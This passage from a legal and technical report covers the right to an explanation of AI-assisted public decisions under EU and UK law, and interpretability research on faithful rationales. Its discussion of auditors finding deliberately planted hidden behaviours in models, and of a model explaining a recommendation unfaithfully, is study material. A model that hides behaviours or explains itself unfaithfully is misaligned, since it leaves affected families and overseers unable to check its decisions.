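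Many public decisions fall outside Article 86 because the system is not high-risk. Annex III has no general category for permits, and the 2026 regulation amending the AI Act mentions tools that assess permit and licence applications as an example of bias in "other AI systems". A provider can also conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task, but must document that assessment. This exception might cover the search tool in the LEGALESE trial, but it excludes systems that profile people, such as a classifier that scores individual families.

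A supplier may sell a general-purpose model as an office assistant designed for writing and summarizing. If a municipality uses the assistant to assess eligibility for benefits, Article 25 can make the municipality the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow.

### Transparency and human oversight

Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who use the system. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover topics including the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that allows people to oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

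As Górski points out, providers owe these duties mainly to deployers, so Parent A cannot invoke them to demand an explanation. The duties still affect what the parent can learn, because a caseworker who receives only a score, with no information about when it tends to be wrong, cannot properly review it or describe its role in the decision.

### A postponed timetable

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. Shortly before, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

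Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation left it unchanged, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It is less certain whether anyone can use this right yet, for two reasons.

Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the postponed part. A municipality could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 applies to none before then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists the relevant systems, and that the legislature would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted to.

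The other reason is a transitional rule, Article 111(2). For high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the AI Act applies to operators only if the design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Read literally, Article 111(2) covers the whole Act, including Article 86, so the right to an explanation might not apply for almost four years to a classifier that a municipality introduced in 2026.

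The delay also affects Article 26, which requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system in Annex III makes or assists with decisions about them. That duty now starts in December 2027. Until then, Parent A might have a right to an explanation of a classifier without being told that it exists, unless national law requires the municipality to disclose it.

### "Solely", "on the basis of" and "involves"

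EU law has a third trigger in the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. The directive covers lenders, not benefit authorities, but its wording shows that legislators can draft a right to an explanation much more broadly. Under Article 18(8), consumers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation whenever a creditworthiness check "involves" automated processing of their personal data. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask for a review.

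Suppose a caseworker sees Parent A's low score, reads the whole file, calls the doctor and then refuses the application for her own reasons, of which the score is one. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because the decision is not solely automated. The decision may well be one made on the basis of the system's output under the AI Act, which does not define how much the output must contribute. If the Consumer Credit Directive's wording applied to benefits, it would clearly cover this case, because the process involved automated processing. Górski considers this trigger much clearer than the GDPR's and its threshold much lower.

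Because the GDPR trigger is narrow, a model can influence thousands of refusals, yet the people affected may have no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn its logic if an official genuinely reviewed each one. There is a good argument for treating reviewed decisions differently, since an official who really decided can give her own reasons and answer for them. The argument is weaker if the model determined which files she examined closely, or presented the facts in a way that made a refusal look obvious. She may not be aware of that influence, in which case her reasons will not mention it.

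The GDPR's general right of access narrows this gap because it does not depend on full automation. A score about an identifiable applicant is personal data, and the Court of Justice treated CK's credit profile as such. Parent A could therefore normally obtain the score and the personal data that the municipality fed into the model, even if a caseworker made the decision. In that case, however, the parent could not use Article 15(1)(h) to demand an explanation of how the data led to the score.

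### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by solely automated means if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, although tighter restrictions remain for health data and other sensitive categories. These safeguards require organisations to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

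Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that Article 22C does not help people if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. UK law therefore has the same gap as the GDPR, and the AI Act does not apply in the UK to fill it. Huq looks for an answer in the duty to inquire, a much older rule of English administrative law.

The duty takes its name from *Tameside*, a 1976 case about schools. A council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with schools open to all. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. The education secretary doubted that the council could organise the selection of pupils in time, particularly as teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the original plan. The House of Lords found the order unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the education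 secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

Huq argues that the same duty governs officials who act on an AI recommendation. If the recommendation materially influences a decision, they must inquire into the facts of the case and into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far they must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the system. An English council with a classifier like the one in Parent A's case might have to find out how the supplier tested it, whether the tests included children with anxiety, and how often it wrongly gave eligible families a low score.

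Huq's argument extends settled principles to a new situation and does not claim that the courts have already decided the point. The main obstacle is the courts' restraint. Under later rulings, the authority chooses what to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because when an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

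Even if courts accept the argument, the duty to inquire does not replace a right to an explanation. It requires the official to know enough about the system, but does not by itself entitle the applicant to hear what the official found out. In practice, the duty would matter in court, where an authority that had never asked for test results could lose its case.

### Which right covers which use?

The table applies these rules to the possible uses of a model in Parent A's case. The ordinary duty to give reasons applies to a refusal in every row, while the Consumer Credit Directive applies in none. The AI Act column does not account for the uncertainty about dates, and the UK column covers a comparable application handled by an English council.

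| Use of the model | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier refuses the application and no official takes part | Apply: the municipality needs a legal basis for automating the decision and must explain it on request | Adds little where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation | Article 22C applies, with tighter restrictions because of the health data |
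| A caseworker approves the classifier's score unread | Apply: a token review does not count as human involvement | Adds little, as above | Article 22C applies, because the human involvement is not meaningful |
| A caseworker weighs the score against the whole file | Probably do not apply, unless she draws strongly on the score; the parent can still ask to see it | Probably applies: the parent can learn the score's role and the main elements of the decision | Article 22C does not apply; on Huq's argument, the council must inquire into the classifier's reliability |
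| A search tool finds similar past cases, which the caseworker reads | Do not apply | Doubtful: the tool may be merely preparatory, and the caseworker relies on the old decisions themselves | Article 22C does not apply; the duty to inquire is probably light |
| A generative model proposes the outcome and drafts the reasons, and the caseworker edits them | Depend on whether she really reconsiders the outcome | Probably applies, if the municipality's use makes the system high-risk | Article 22C depends on the same question; if she does reconsider, Huq's argument applies |
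| A generative model only words a decision that the caseworker has already made | Do not apply | Probably does not apply, because the output is not the basis of the decision | Article 22C does not apply; the caseworker must still check the text |

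## Must the authority explain the model, or only justify the decision?

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the reasons for a refusal must also explain the model that contributed to it. Some argue that a sound legal justification is enough, even if nobody can explain how the model arrived at its score. Critics reply that such a justification can hide the factor that actually decided the case.

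### The comparison with a caseworker's brain

The argument of Olsen and colleagues for justification alone runs roughly as follows:

1. The duty to give reasons exists mainly so that people can challenge a decision in law and courts can review it.
2. To do this, people need to know the legal basis, the most important facts and how the authority connected the two.
3. A causal explanation does not tell them this. Even a complete record of a caseworker's neurons would not show why a child's illness falls outside the statute.
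4. The law has never required such a record from officials, and it should apply the same standard to machines.
5. An authority may therefore use an opaque model if it gives sufficient legal reasons for the decision.

Olsen and colleagues extend the comparison by noting that authorities don't have to describe a caseworker's education or psychological profile either, or the circuits that connect her keyboard to the computer. The exception is a system whose programmers have written the legal reasoning into the code, because a description of its computation does show how the law led to the result. Olsen and colleagues favour more transparent AI in general because it would help people trust the technology, but they don't consider this transparency part of the duty to give reasons.

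The third premise is convincing about neurons and parameters, since Parent A could do nothing with a list of either. But people can describe the causes of a decision at more than one level. If a caseworker refused an application because she disliked the family, her dislike would be very important to them, though a record of her neurons would be useless. "The postcode lowered the score" is the same kind of causal explanation for a model, and anyone can understand it and see why it might matter in law.

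### Does a justification need a motive?

Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, reject the comparison with brain chemistry because administrative law is concerned with the considerations an official actually took into account. People are not black boxes in this respect, they argue, because anyone can ask an official for her reasons and examine the decision in light of them. They see reason-giving as a way of respecting people's agency, so they count it as a moral loss when an authority relies on predictions nobody can understand, although efficiency may sometimes justify it. Their criticism covers only predictions that people cannot check for themselves. A facial recognition match, for example, is exempt because an official can compare the photographs.

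Slosser and Olsen (2025), who are among those criticized, reply in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*. They agree that brain chemistry does not justify a decision, but deny that a justification has to come from somebody's motive. They argue that only the quality of the reasons should count, because a caseworker's real motive is hidden and may have nothing to do with what makes the decision lawful. If motives matter, they are the institution's, since an official who explains a decision reconstructs why the municipality made it, not what she personally felt. Slosser and Olsen add that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour, and that this is a major reason why the law requires decisions to be explained and reviewable.

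A study by Johansson and colleagues supports this last point. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, discusses this study but argues that human reasons have another function, because people who state a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. A caseworker who tells one family that nine months is too short will feel some pressure to treat the next nine-month case the same way. A system that generates explanations for a classifier does not change how the classifier scores the next family. Peters concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's.

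However, under *Chenery* and according to the German experts on the kiosk case, good reasons are not enough unless the authority actually based its decision on them.

The appeal to the institution's motives can also count against Slosser and Olsen's argument. If a municipality has bought a classifier, approved it and built it into its procedure, the classifier is part of how the municipality decides. A factor that regularly changes the classifier's score is then much closer to an institutional reason than to a private motive, such as a caseworker's irritation.

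### What counts as a justification?

Several other writers put justification before technical explanation, but they mean different things by "justification". The differences matter when a letter is convincing but untrue.

Górski, who writes about bank credit, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it. Most technical methods describe discovery. When researchers showed lawyers texts in which software had marked the passages most relevant to a model's output, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. Górski wants applicants to receive the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that connects them. A Polish judge cannot justify a ruling just by citing an expert's conclusion, and a bank should not be able to rely on a score alone either.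 However, Górski reads the right to an explanation as covering both technical explanation and legal justification, and thinks developers need the technical kind to look for errors and bias. Górski therefore asks for more than Olsen and colleagues do.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) treat justification as ethical rather than legal in *Justifiability and AI*. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the action is right. A man who gives blood just to get tested for an infectious disease has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, because he could see a doctor instead, without putting patients at risk. They argue that a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms, and that people can trust such a model without understanding it if it is also reliable.

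Babic and colleagues argue that understanding an algorithm does not guarantee trust in it. They imagine a fully transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would indeed trust it less, but the example also supports explaining the model, because people would be unlikely to discover the flaw unless someone understood how the algorithm worked.

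Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, use "justification" for the goals and values behind a whole system. Their example is a system that Austria's employment service planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. They propose giving jobseekers information sheets that set out the ethical principles behind the system and the arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm them. They argue that people affected by a decision need a justification in addition to a factual explanation. A justification without the facts can satisfy its reader even when the system discriminates.

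In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as an account of what actually happened, and a justification as reasons that the recipient can accept. Such reasons can appeal to technical soundness, legal or moral norms, or shared values, or they can emerge from a genuine exchange of arguments. Tajouri and colleagues consider an exchange the most promising approach when the parties' interests conflict. They also recognise that an organisation may choose acceptable reasons over true ones. For example, a company might reject job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood and claim it wants to support the local economy.

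They find something similar in French university admissions. The rules forbid universities to select master's students by their grades, but one programme director said they do so in practice. The admissions platform then gives a "satisfactory level" as the ground for refusal, while successful applicants have an "excellent level". Decisions made by people can therefore have concealed grounds too. The example also shows why acceptance is a poor test of legality. Parent A might accept an unlawful refusal, or reject a lawful one because so much depends on the decision.

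### A low score because of a postcode

Suppose Parent A's son has epilepsy. His doctor expects it to last for many years, so it is clearly chronic. The case depends on whether it affects his daily life severely enough to count as serious. The doctor describes several seizures a month, while the school reports that he takes part in most lessons. A conscientious caseworker could decide either way.

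The municipality's classifier gives the application a low score because of the family's postcode. Caseworkers used to approve fewer applications from that district, perhaps because families there sent in fewer specialist reports, and the classifier has learned this pattern. The caseworker sees the score but not what lowered it. She refuses the application and writes in her letter that the epilepsy is not serious because the boy takes part in most lessons. She cites the right rule, describes the evidence and responds to the parent's arguments.

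The letter would read the same whatever part the score had played. She may have formed her view from the file and ignored the score, in which case the letter is true. The score may have decided a close case by making her give more weight to the school's report, and she would then sincerely believe her letter. Or she may have followed the score and looked for a reason afterwards. The appeals board could question her, but she could not tell it about the postcode, because she never knew about it. If a language model had recommended the refusal, the board could ask it why, but the answer might not reflect what had produced the recommendation.

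The dispute depends largely on how one reads the Danish requirement to state the grounds correctly. If the grounds only have to support the refusal, the letter is correct as long as the evidence allows the conclusion that the epilepsy is not serious. If they have to be the grounds that led to the refusal, the letter is false when the score alone decided the case, and at best incomplete when the score helped decide it. Olsen and colleagues accept that reasons must be truthful, so their conclusion holds only if the first reading is right or a procedure ensures that the stated grounds are the real ones.

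Babic and colleagues seem to support the weaker reading only in part. They compare the review of an AI decision to an appeal, where the appeal judge examines the reasons that the trial judge gave, not what really moved her. But they allow for extreme exceptions, such as evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, and they say that the more an account misleads, the worse it is as a justification. Reliance on a postcode resembles the bribe in that it is an improper influence that a well-written judgment or letter would not reveal. However, the influence of a postcode will probably remain unknown unless someone tests the model, whereas a bribe may leave a payment or a witness.

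Parent A can challenge the reason given in the letter with a neurologist's statement about the seizures, and may well win on appeal. However, the parent cannot learn from the letter that a family in another district with the same medical evidence might have received the benefit. If many people in Parent A's district belong to an ethnic minority, this pattern could amount to indirect discrimination, but the parent would have no reason to raise it.

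The harm is larger when one model handles every case, because a prejudiced caseworker would affect only her own cases and her colleagues' decisions might expose her. Suppose 1,000 families from the district apply over several years, the score causes 50 wrongful refusals, and one in ten of those 50 families complains. The appeals board receives five complaints, all about the severity of an illness. It could correct all five without discovering the postcode problem, and the other 45 families would get nothing.

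These figures are invented, but the Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that the danger is real. Górski recounts that opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families, and that officials relied on the results without knowing how they were produced. Kolārová and Schmude argue that individual complaints cannot repair faults of this kind, so institutions must be responsible for finding them. But once someone has found a shared fault, the municipality can correct it in one place.

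### Testing the outcomes

Those who think justification is enough can reply that an authority should look for such patterns in its results, without trying to explain the model. Babic and colleagues describe a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The rule may still be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the doctors' measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. An authority can find such a disparity by checking its results, but somebody still has to investigate the cause.

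The municipality could compare applications with similar medical evidence. Imagine that it refused 90 of 200 from the district (45 percent) and 240 of 800 from elsewhere (30 percent). A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the variation that chance alone would normally produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications, and p is the overall refusal rate, 33 percent. z is about 4, and chance rarely produces a value above 2. In a municipality with a tenth as many applications and the same refusal rates, z would be only about 1.3, so the same bias could easily be mistaken for chance. The test also requires someone to judge which medical evidence is similar without simply relying on the earlier decisions.

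With access to the model, the municipality could also vary the input, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest, by changing only the postcode in an application and running the model again. If the score rises, the postcode matters. Even if the score stays the same, it may still depend on the district through the name of the school or clinic. Górski warns that apparently neutral data can stand in for race or gender in this way.

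A successful postcode test produces a simple causal explanation. Anyone who uses such tests to argue that the authority need only justify its decision therefore accepts that the authority must learn something about what drives the model, even if the letter doesn't mention it. The remaining dispute is about who needs this knowledge and how exact it must be, which depends partly on how to measure faithfulness.

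Olsen and colleagues propose a procedure that could also test whether the algorithm adds bias. The authority would divide its cases at random, let an algorithm draft the decisions in one group and officials draft those in the other, and have a senior official finalize them all. The final decisions would go back into the algorithm's training data. The proposal is mainly meant to keep the algorithm up to date, for example with changes in diagnosis. But because the cases are divided at random, the groups should contain similar families, so a higher refusal rate for the district in the algorithm's group would suggest that the algorithm is responsible. The comparison can reveal only bias that the algorithm adds. If today's officials still treat the district as their predecessors did, the refusal rates may look the same in both groups.

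### Reconsidering the case without the score

The other main reply is that an official should decide the case again for herself. The caseworker would read Parent A's file, decide whether the epilepsy is serious, and record her reasons before seeing the postcode score, so the score could not influence her conclusion. If she kept to it, the letter would give the real grounds for the decision, and the municipality would not need to explain the classifier to make the letter truthful. This would also largely meet Sarid and Ben-Zvi's objection, because she would have checked the prediction independently. US courts have accepted a similar solution in criminal law. In a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, the court accepted the lack of an explanation, according to Górski, because the decision had a separate rationale.

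Olsen and colleagues suggest a stricter version, which they call an "administrative Turing test" after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. An official and an algorithm each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, finalizes the case using the more convincing one. If the drafts reach opposite results, the senior official at least learns that the case is close. But the senior official could still choose a well-written refusal that cites severity, even if the algorithm refused because of the postcode. The test favors plausible drafts, and it saves little work if an official has to draft every case anyway.

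Reconsideration is harder when the official and the model disagree. Suppose the caseworker finds the epilepsy serious and then sees the low score. The classifier may have picked up a detail she missed, or it may have reacted to the postcode, and she cannot tell which from the score alone. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues that even an accurate system can make final decisions worse if its users get no explanations. She could protect the family by always keeping to her own reasons, but then the municipality would gain nothing from the score. If the score sometimes changes her mind, the municipality needs to know what affects the score before it can be sure that her letter is true.

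## How do legal demands differ from the aims of interpretability research?

Interpretability research, which some researchers call explainable AI, studies how trained models turn inputs into outputs. Officials can use its methods to investigate what affects a classifier's score. The methods range from marking the words that lowered an application's score to tracing calculations inside the model. Nearly all of this work produces causal explanations, which researchers judge by different standards from those lawyers apply to a refusal letter.

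### Two standards for a good explanation

| | Duty to give reasons | Interpretability research |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let the person challenge the decision and let others check that it is lawful | Understand, predict and correct what a model does |
| Object explained | The decision: how the law applies to the facts | The model: how it computed an output |
| Reader | The applicant, an appeal body or a court | Mostly researchers and developers |
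| Unit | One case | One output, one part of the model, or the whole model |
| Test of success | The reasons are true, understandable and legally adequate | The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the input or the model |
| Consequence of failure | An appeal body may annul the decision, and meanwhile a family may go without support | Researchers hold a wrong theory, and developers may miss a fault or repair the wrong part |

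*Explainable AI and Law* (Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues, 2023) surveys German, French, Danish, UK, EU and European human rights law, and finds that none of them requires an exhaustive causal explanation of a decision. Olsen, who argues elsewhere that justification is enough, co-wrote the survey, so it is not independent support for that argument. The survey adds that officials may still need to understand the technical features of the systems they use.

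The interpretability teams at AI companies mostly look for faults. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the Anthropic team's current work as catching unwanted behaviour during training and use, and investigating its causes afterwards. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards practical safety problems. An explanation that helps a developer find a fault serves this purpose even if no applicant could understand it.

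Research on legal texts is closer to what an authority needs, but researchers have not settled what to explain. In *Explainable NLLP*, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues surveyed 40 papers that apply explanation methods to software for legal language. Almost all explain single outputs, and only a handful describe how a model behaves across many cases, which an auditor looking for bias would want to know. Resck and colleagues also found no standard way of evaluating the explanations. They conclude that the legal field needs explanations of the legal reasoning, to support the decision, and of the model's workings, to check for discrimination.

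*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applies the auditing standard that two auditors who examine the same system should reach the same conclusion. A company might file a description of a circuit, a small part of a network that researchers identify as the source of a particular behaviour, as part of the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. The paper argues that the current evidence for circuits is not good enough for this, because a second analyst with the same model and tool might file an incompatible description.

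### What studies of neurons could give an appeal body

Much recent work concerns neurons, the small units in a network that each combine many inputs into one number and pass it on. Researchers long believed that a single neuron often mixes unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread such examples. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimates that, in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic,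 examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. A fact is usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to it.

Researchers can also test whether they have described a neuron correctly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave a second model short descriptions of neurons and asked it to predict which passages would activate them. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. Even when each neuron is understood, the number of neurons remains a problem. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to predict text almost as well as before. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell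 from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

Suppose the municipality in the epilepsy case had built its classifier on an open-weight model, and an expert found a neuron that responds to the family's district, switched it off, and saw the score for Parent A's application rise. The appeals board would have good evidence that the district affects the score. This test could reveal more than changing the postcode in the application, because the same neuron might also respond to the names of the local school and clinic. The board could ask the municipality to reconsider the case and look for others like it.

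The finding would not help the board decide whether the boy's epilepsy is serious, because that depends on the medical evidence and the statute. It also would not show whether the caseworker relied on the score.

The board would also learn little if the expert found no such neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that researchers may identify one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), nobody can yet reliably verify for a regulator that a dangerous mechanism is absent, even in an open-weight model. A municipality that presented the expert's null result as proof that its classifier ignores the district would be overstating the evidence.

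Most appeal bodies could not judge such a study themselves. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that courts could check whether someone carried out a suitable analysis and whether technical experts reviewed it, as they already do with scientific evidence. It accepts that current techniques offer only limited insight into large models.

Auditors have a more immediate use for this research. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after further training, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A municipality that trained an open-weight model on its old case files could make the same comparison. However, the study used models deliberately given a hidden behaviour, and a slight bias from old files may be harder to find.

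### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers cannot directly check whether an explanation matches a model's true reasons, so they measure its faithfulness indirectly. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two common measures for rationales, which are passages of the input text presented as the basis for the output. Sufficiency is high if the model stays confident in its prediction when it receives only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence when it receives the input without the rationale.

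Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, use normalized versions of both. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it receives the full text, the rationale alone, the rest of the text, or a blank text in which every word is masked. The formulas are:

- Suff(rationale) = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale))
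- Suff(blank) = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(blank))
- Comp = max(0, p(full) − p(rest))
- Normalized sufficiency = (Suff(rationale) − Suff(blank)) / (1 − Suff(blank))
- Normalized comprehensiveness = Comp / (1 − Suff(blank))

Suppose a classifier predicts that the municipality will refuse an application, and the proposed rationale is the doctor's sentence that the child's anxiety will pass within nine months. The model's confidence in a refusal is 0.90 with the full text, 0.85 with this sentence alone, 0.60 with the sentence removed, and 0.50 with a blank text.

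The sufficiency of the sentence is 1 − (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.95, and that of the blank text is 1 − (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60. Normalized sufficiency is therefore (0.95 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.875. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, which gives a normalized value of 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

The full text raises the model's confidence by 0.40 compared with a blank page. The doctor's sentence alone produces 87.5 percent of that increase, and removing the sentence from the full text eliminates 75 percent of it. The second figure is lower because the rest of the file repeats some of the same information, perhaps in the school's report.

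Other measures of faithfulness rely on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the conclusions of these measures can vary between tasks and models, and describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. An authority that buys a system with "faithful explanations" should therefore ask which measure the supplier used.

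### A test with human rights cases

Namazov and colleagues used these measures to find out whether faithful rationales would also satisfy lawyers. Their cases came from the European Court of Human Rights, which decides complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The classifier had to predict from the text of a case whether the Court had found a violation.

The researchers first had to build a new dataset, because many labels in the existing ones were wrong. In the training part of a dataset from 2019, only 652 of the 3,549 cases labelled as non-violations were actually non-violations. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected them without examining whether a violation had occurred. A municipality would make a similar mistake if it trained a classifier on refusals issued only because documents were missing.

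The team collected about 390,000 cases from the Court's database and kept 89,000 after removing damaged records and non-English texts. A legal expert helped define filters that left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The experiments used all 1,573 non-violations and an equal number of violations, chosen to preserve the mix of Convention articles and years.

The classifier was LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts. It can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers split each case into chunks and had the model combine information from all of them. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The score was 0.76 for Article 6 (the right to a fair trial) and 0.83 for Article 8 (the right to respect for private and family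 life).

The researchers extracted rationales with two methods. One of them, MaRC (Masked Rationale Creation), gives each token a value from 0 to 1, where 0 replaces the token with an empty one and 1 keeps it. MaRC adjusts these values to minimize −L(kept) + L(discarded) + Ω. L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its prediction when it receives the kept or the discarded text, and Ω penalizes long or scattered selections. Minimizing this sum favors short passages that preserve the prediction and leave little support for it in the rest of the text.

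ISR (Instance-Specific Rationale Extraction) combines seven ways of scoring tokens, one of them random. For each case, it uses these scores to pick out passages of different lengths and selects the passage whose removal changes the model's output most. One of the scoring methods, LIME, approximates the model's behaviour around a single input with a simpler model. Another uses attention weights, internal numbers that determine how strongly the model draws on each token.

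The first two columns below give the normalized measures. The last two give the classifier's F1 score on the rationale alone, which should be high, and on the rest of the input, which should be low.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1, rationale only | F1, rationale removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
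| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC clearly scores best on the normalized measures, but it optimizes for almost exactly what they measure. When the classifier is given only MaRC's passages, its F1 score drops from 0.77 to 0.58, not far above the result for random passages. ISR's sufficiency is also close to random. The researchers also removed the highest-scoring tokens from the whole dataset, retrained the classifier, and measured how far its performance fell. Attention weights did best on this test, and ISR did better than MaRC. The claim that the study's rationales are faithful therefore holds mainly for MaRC, and only on some measures.

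### What the lawyers thought

The expert assessment covered ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under each article. Expert A read only the facts of each case, knew which article the state had violated, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then received three sets of passages for each case, one each from Expert A, MaRC and ISR, without the surrounding text. For each set, Expert B decided whether the passages together supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines using pilot cases.

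ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or dates and paragraph numbers. Expert B described ISR's selection from *Malayevy v. Russia*, a case about a disputed flat and an eviction, as "just random words".

Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long connected parts of them, which preserved the order of events. Expert A marked 91 passages, compared with 168 from MaRC and 108 from ISR. Expert B found Expert A's passages far more sufficient than MaRC's, even though MaRC selected more text in total (5,183 tokens against 3,959).

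Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts. This could be because the classifier relies on legally irrelevant facts, or because the extraction method cuts relevant facts into unreadable pieces, and the result does not separate the two problems. *Bul'ková v. Slovakia* concerned a civil case over a flat that had begun in 1999 and was still in court in 2003. MaRC's broken passages from the case include several references to adjourned hearings, which a lawyer could use in a complaint about delay. The sample is also small, because the expert work cost thousands of euros.

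Language models would be cheaper judges, so the team asked three open-weight models to repeat Expert B's assessments. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Llama 3.1 achieved the best result without examples, with a κ of 0.40 for sufficiency (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71) and 0.29 for support (−0.04 to 0.60). Gemma 2 scored −0.03 for sufficiency and −0.23 for support, and Mixtral scored 0.22 and 0.03. When the models received four of Expert B's other assessments as examples, Gemma improved to 0.20 and 0.15, but Llama fell to 0.30 and 0.12.

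With a more formally worded version of those examples, agreement on sufficiency was 0.87 between Gemma and Mixtral, but only about 0.2 between either model and Expert B. An authority that used two models to check its explanations could therefore mistake their agreement for a lawyer's approval. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones might do much better, but the authority would still have to compare them with lawyers before relying on them.

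### When a faithful explanation is unacceptable

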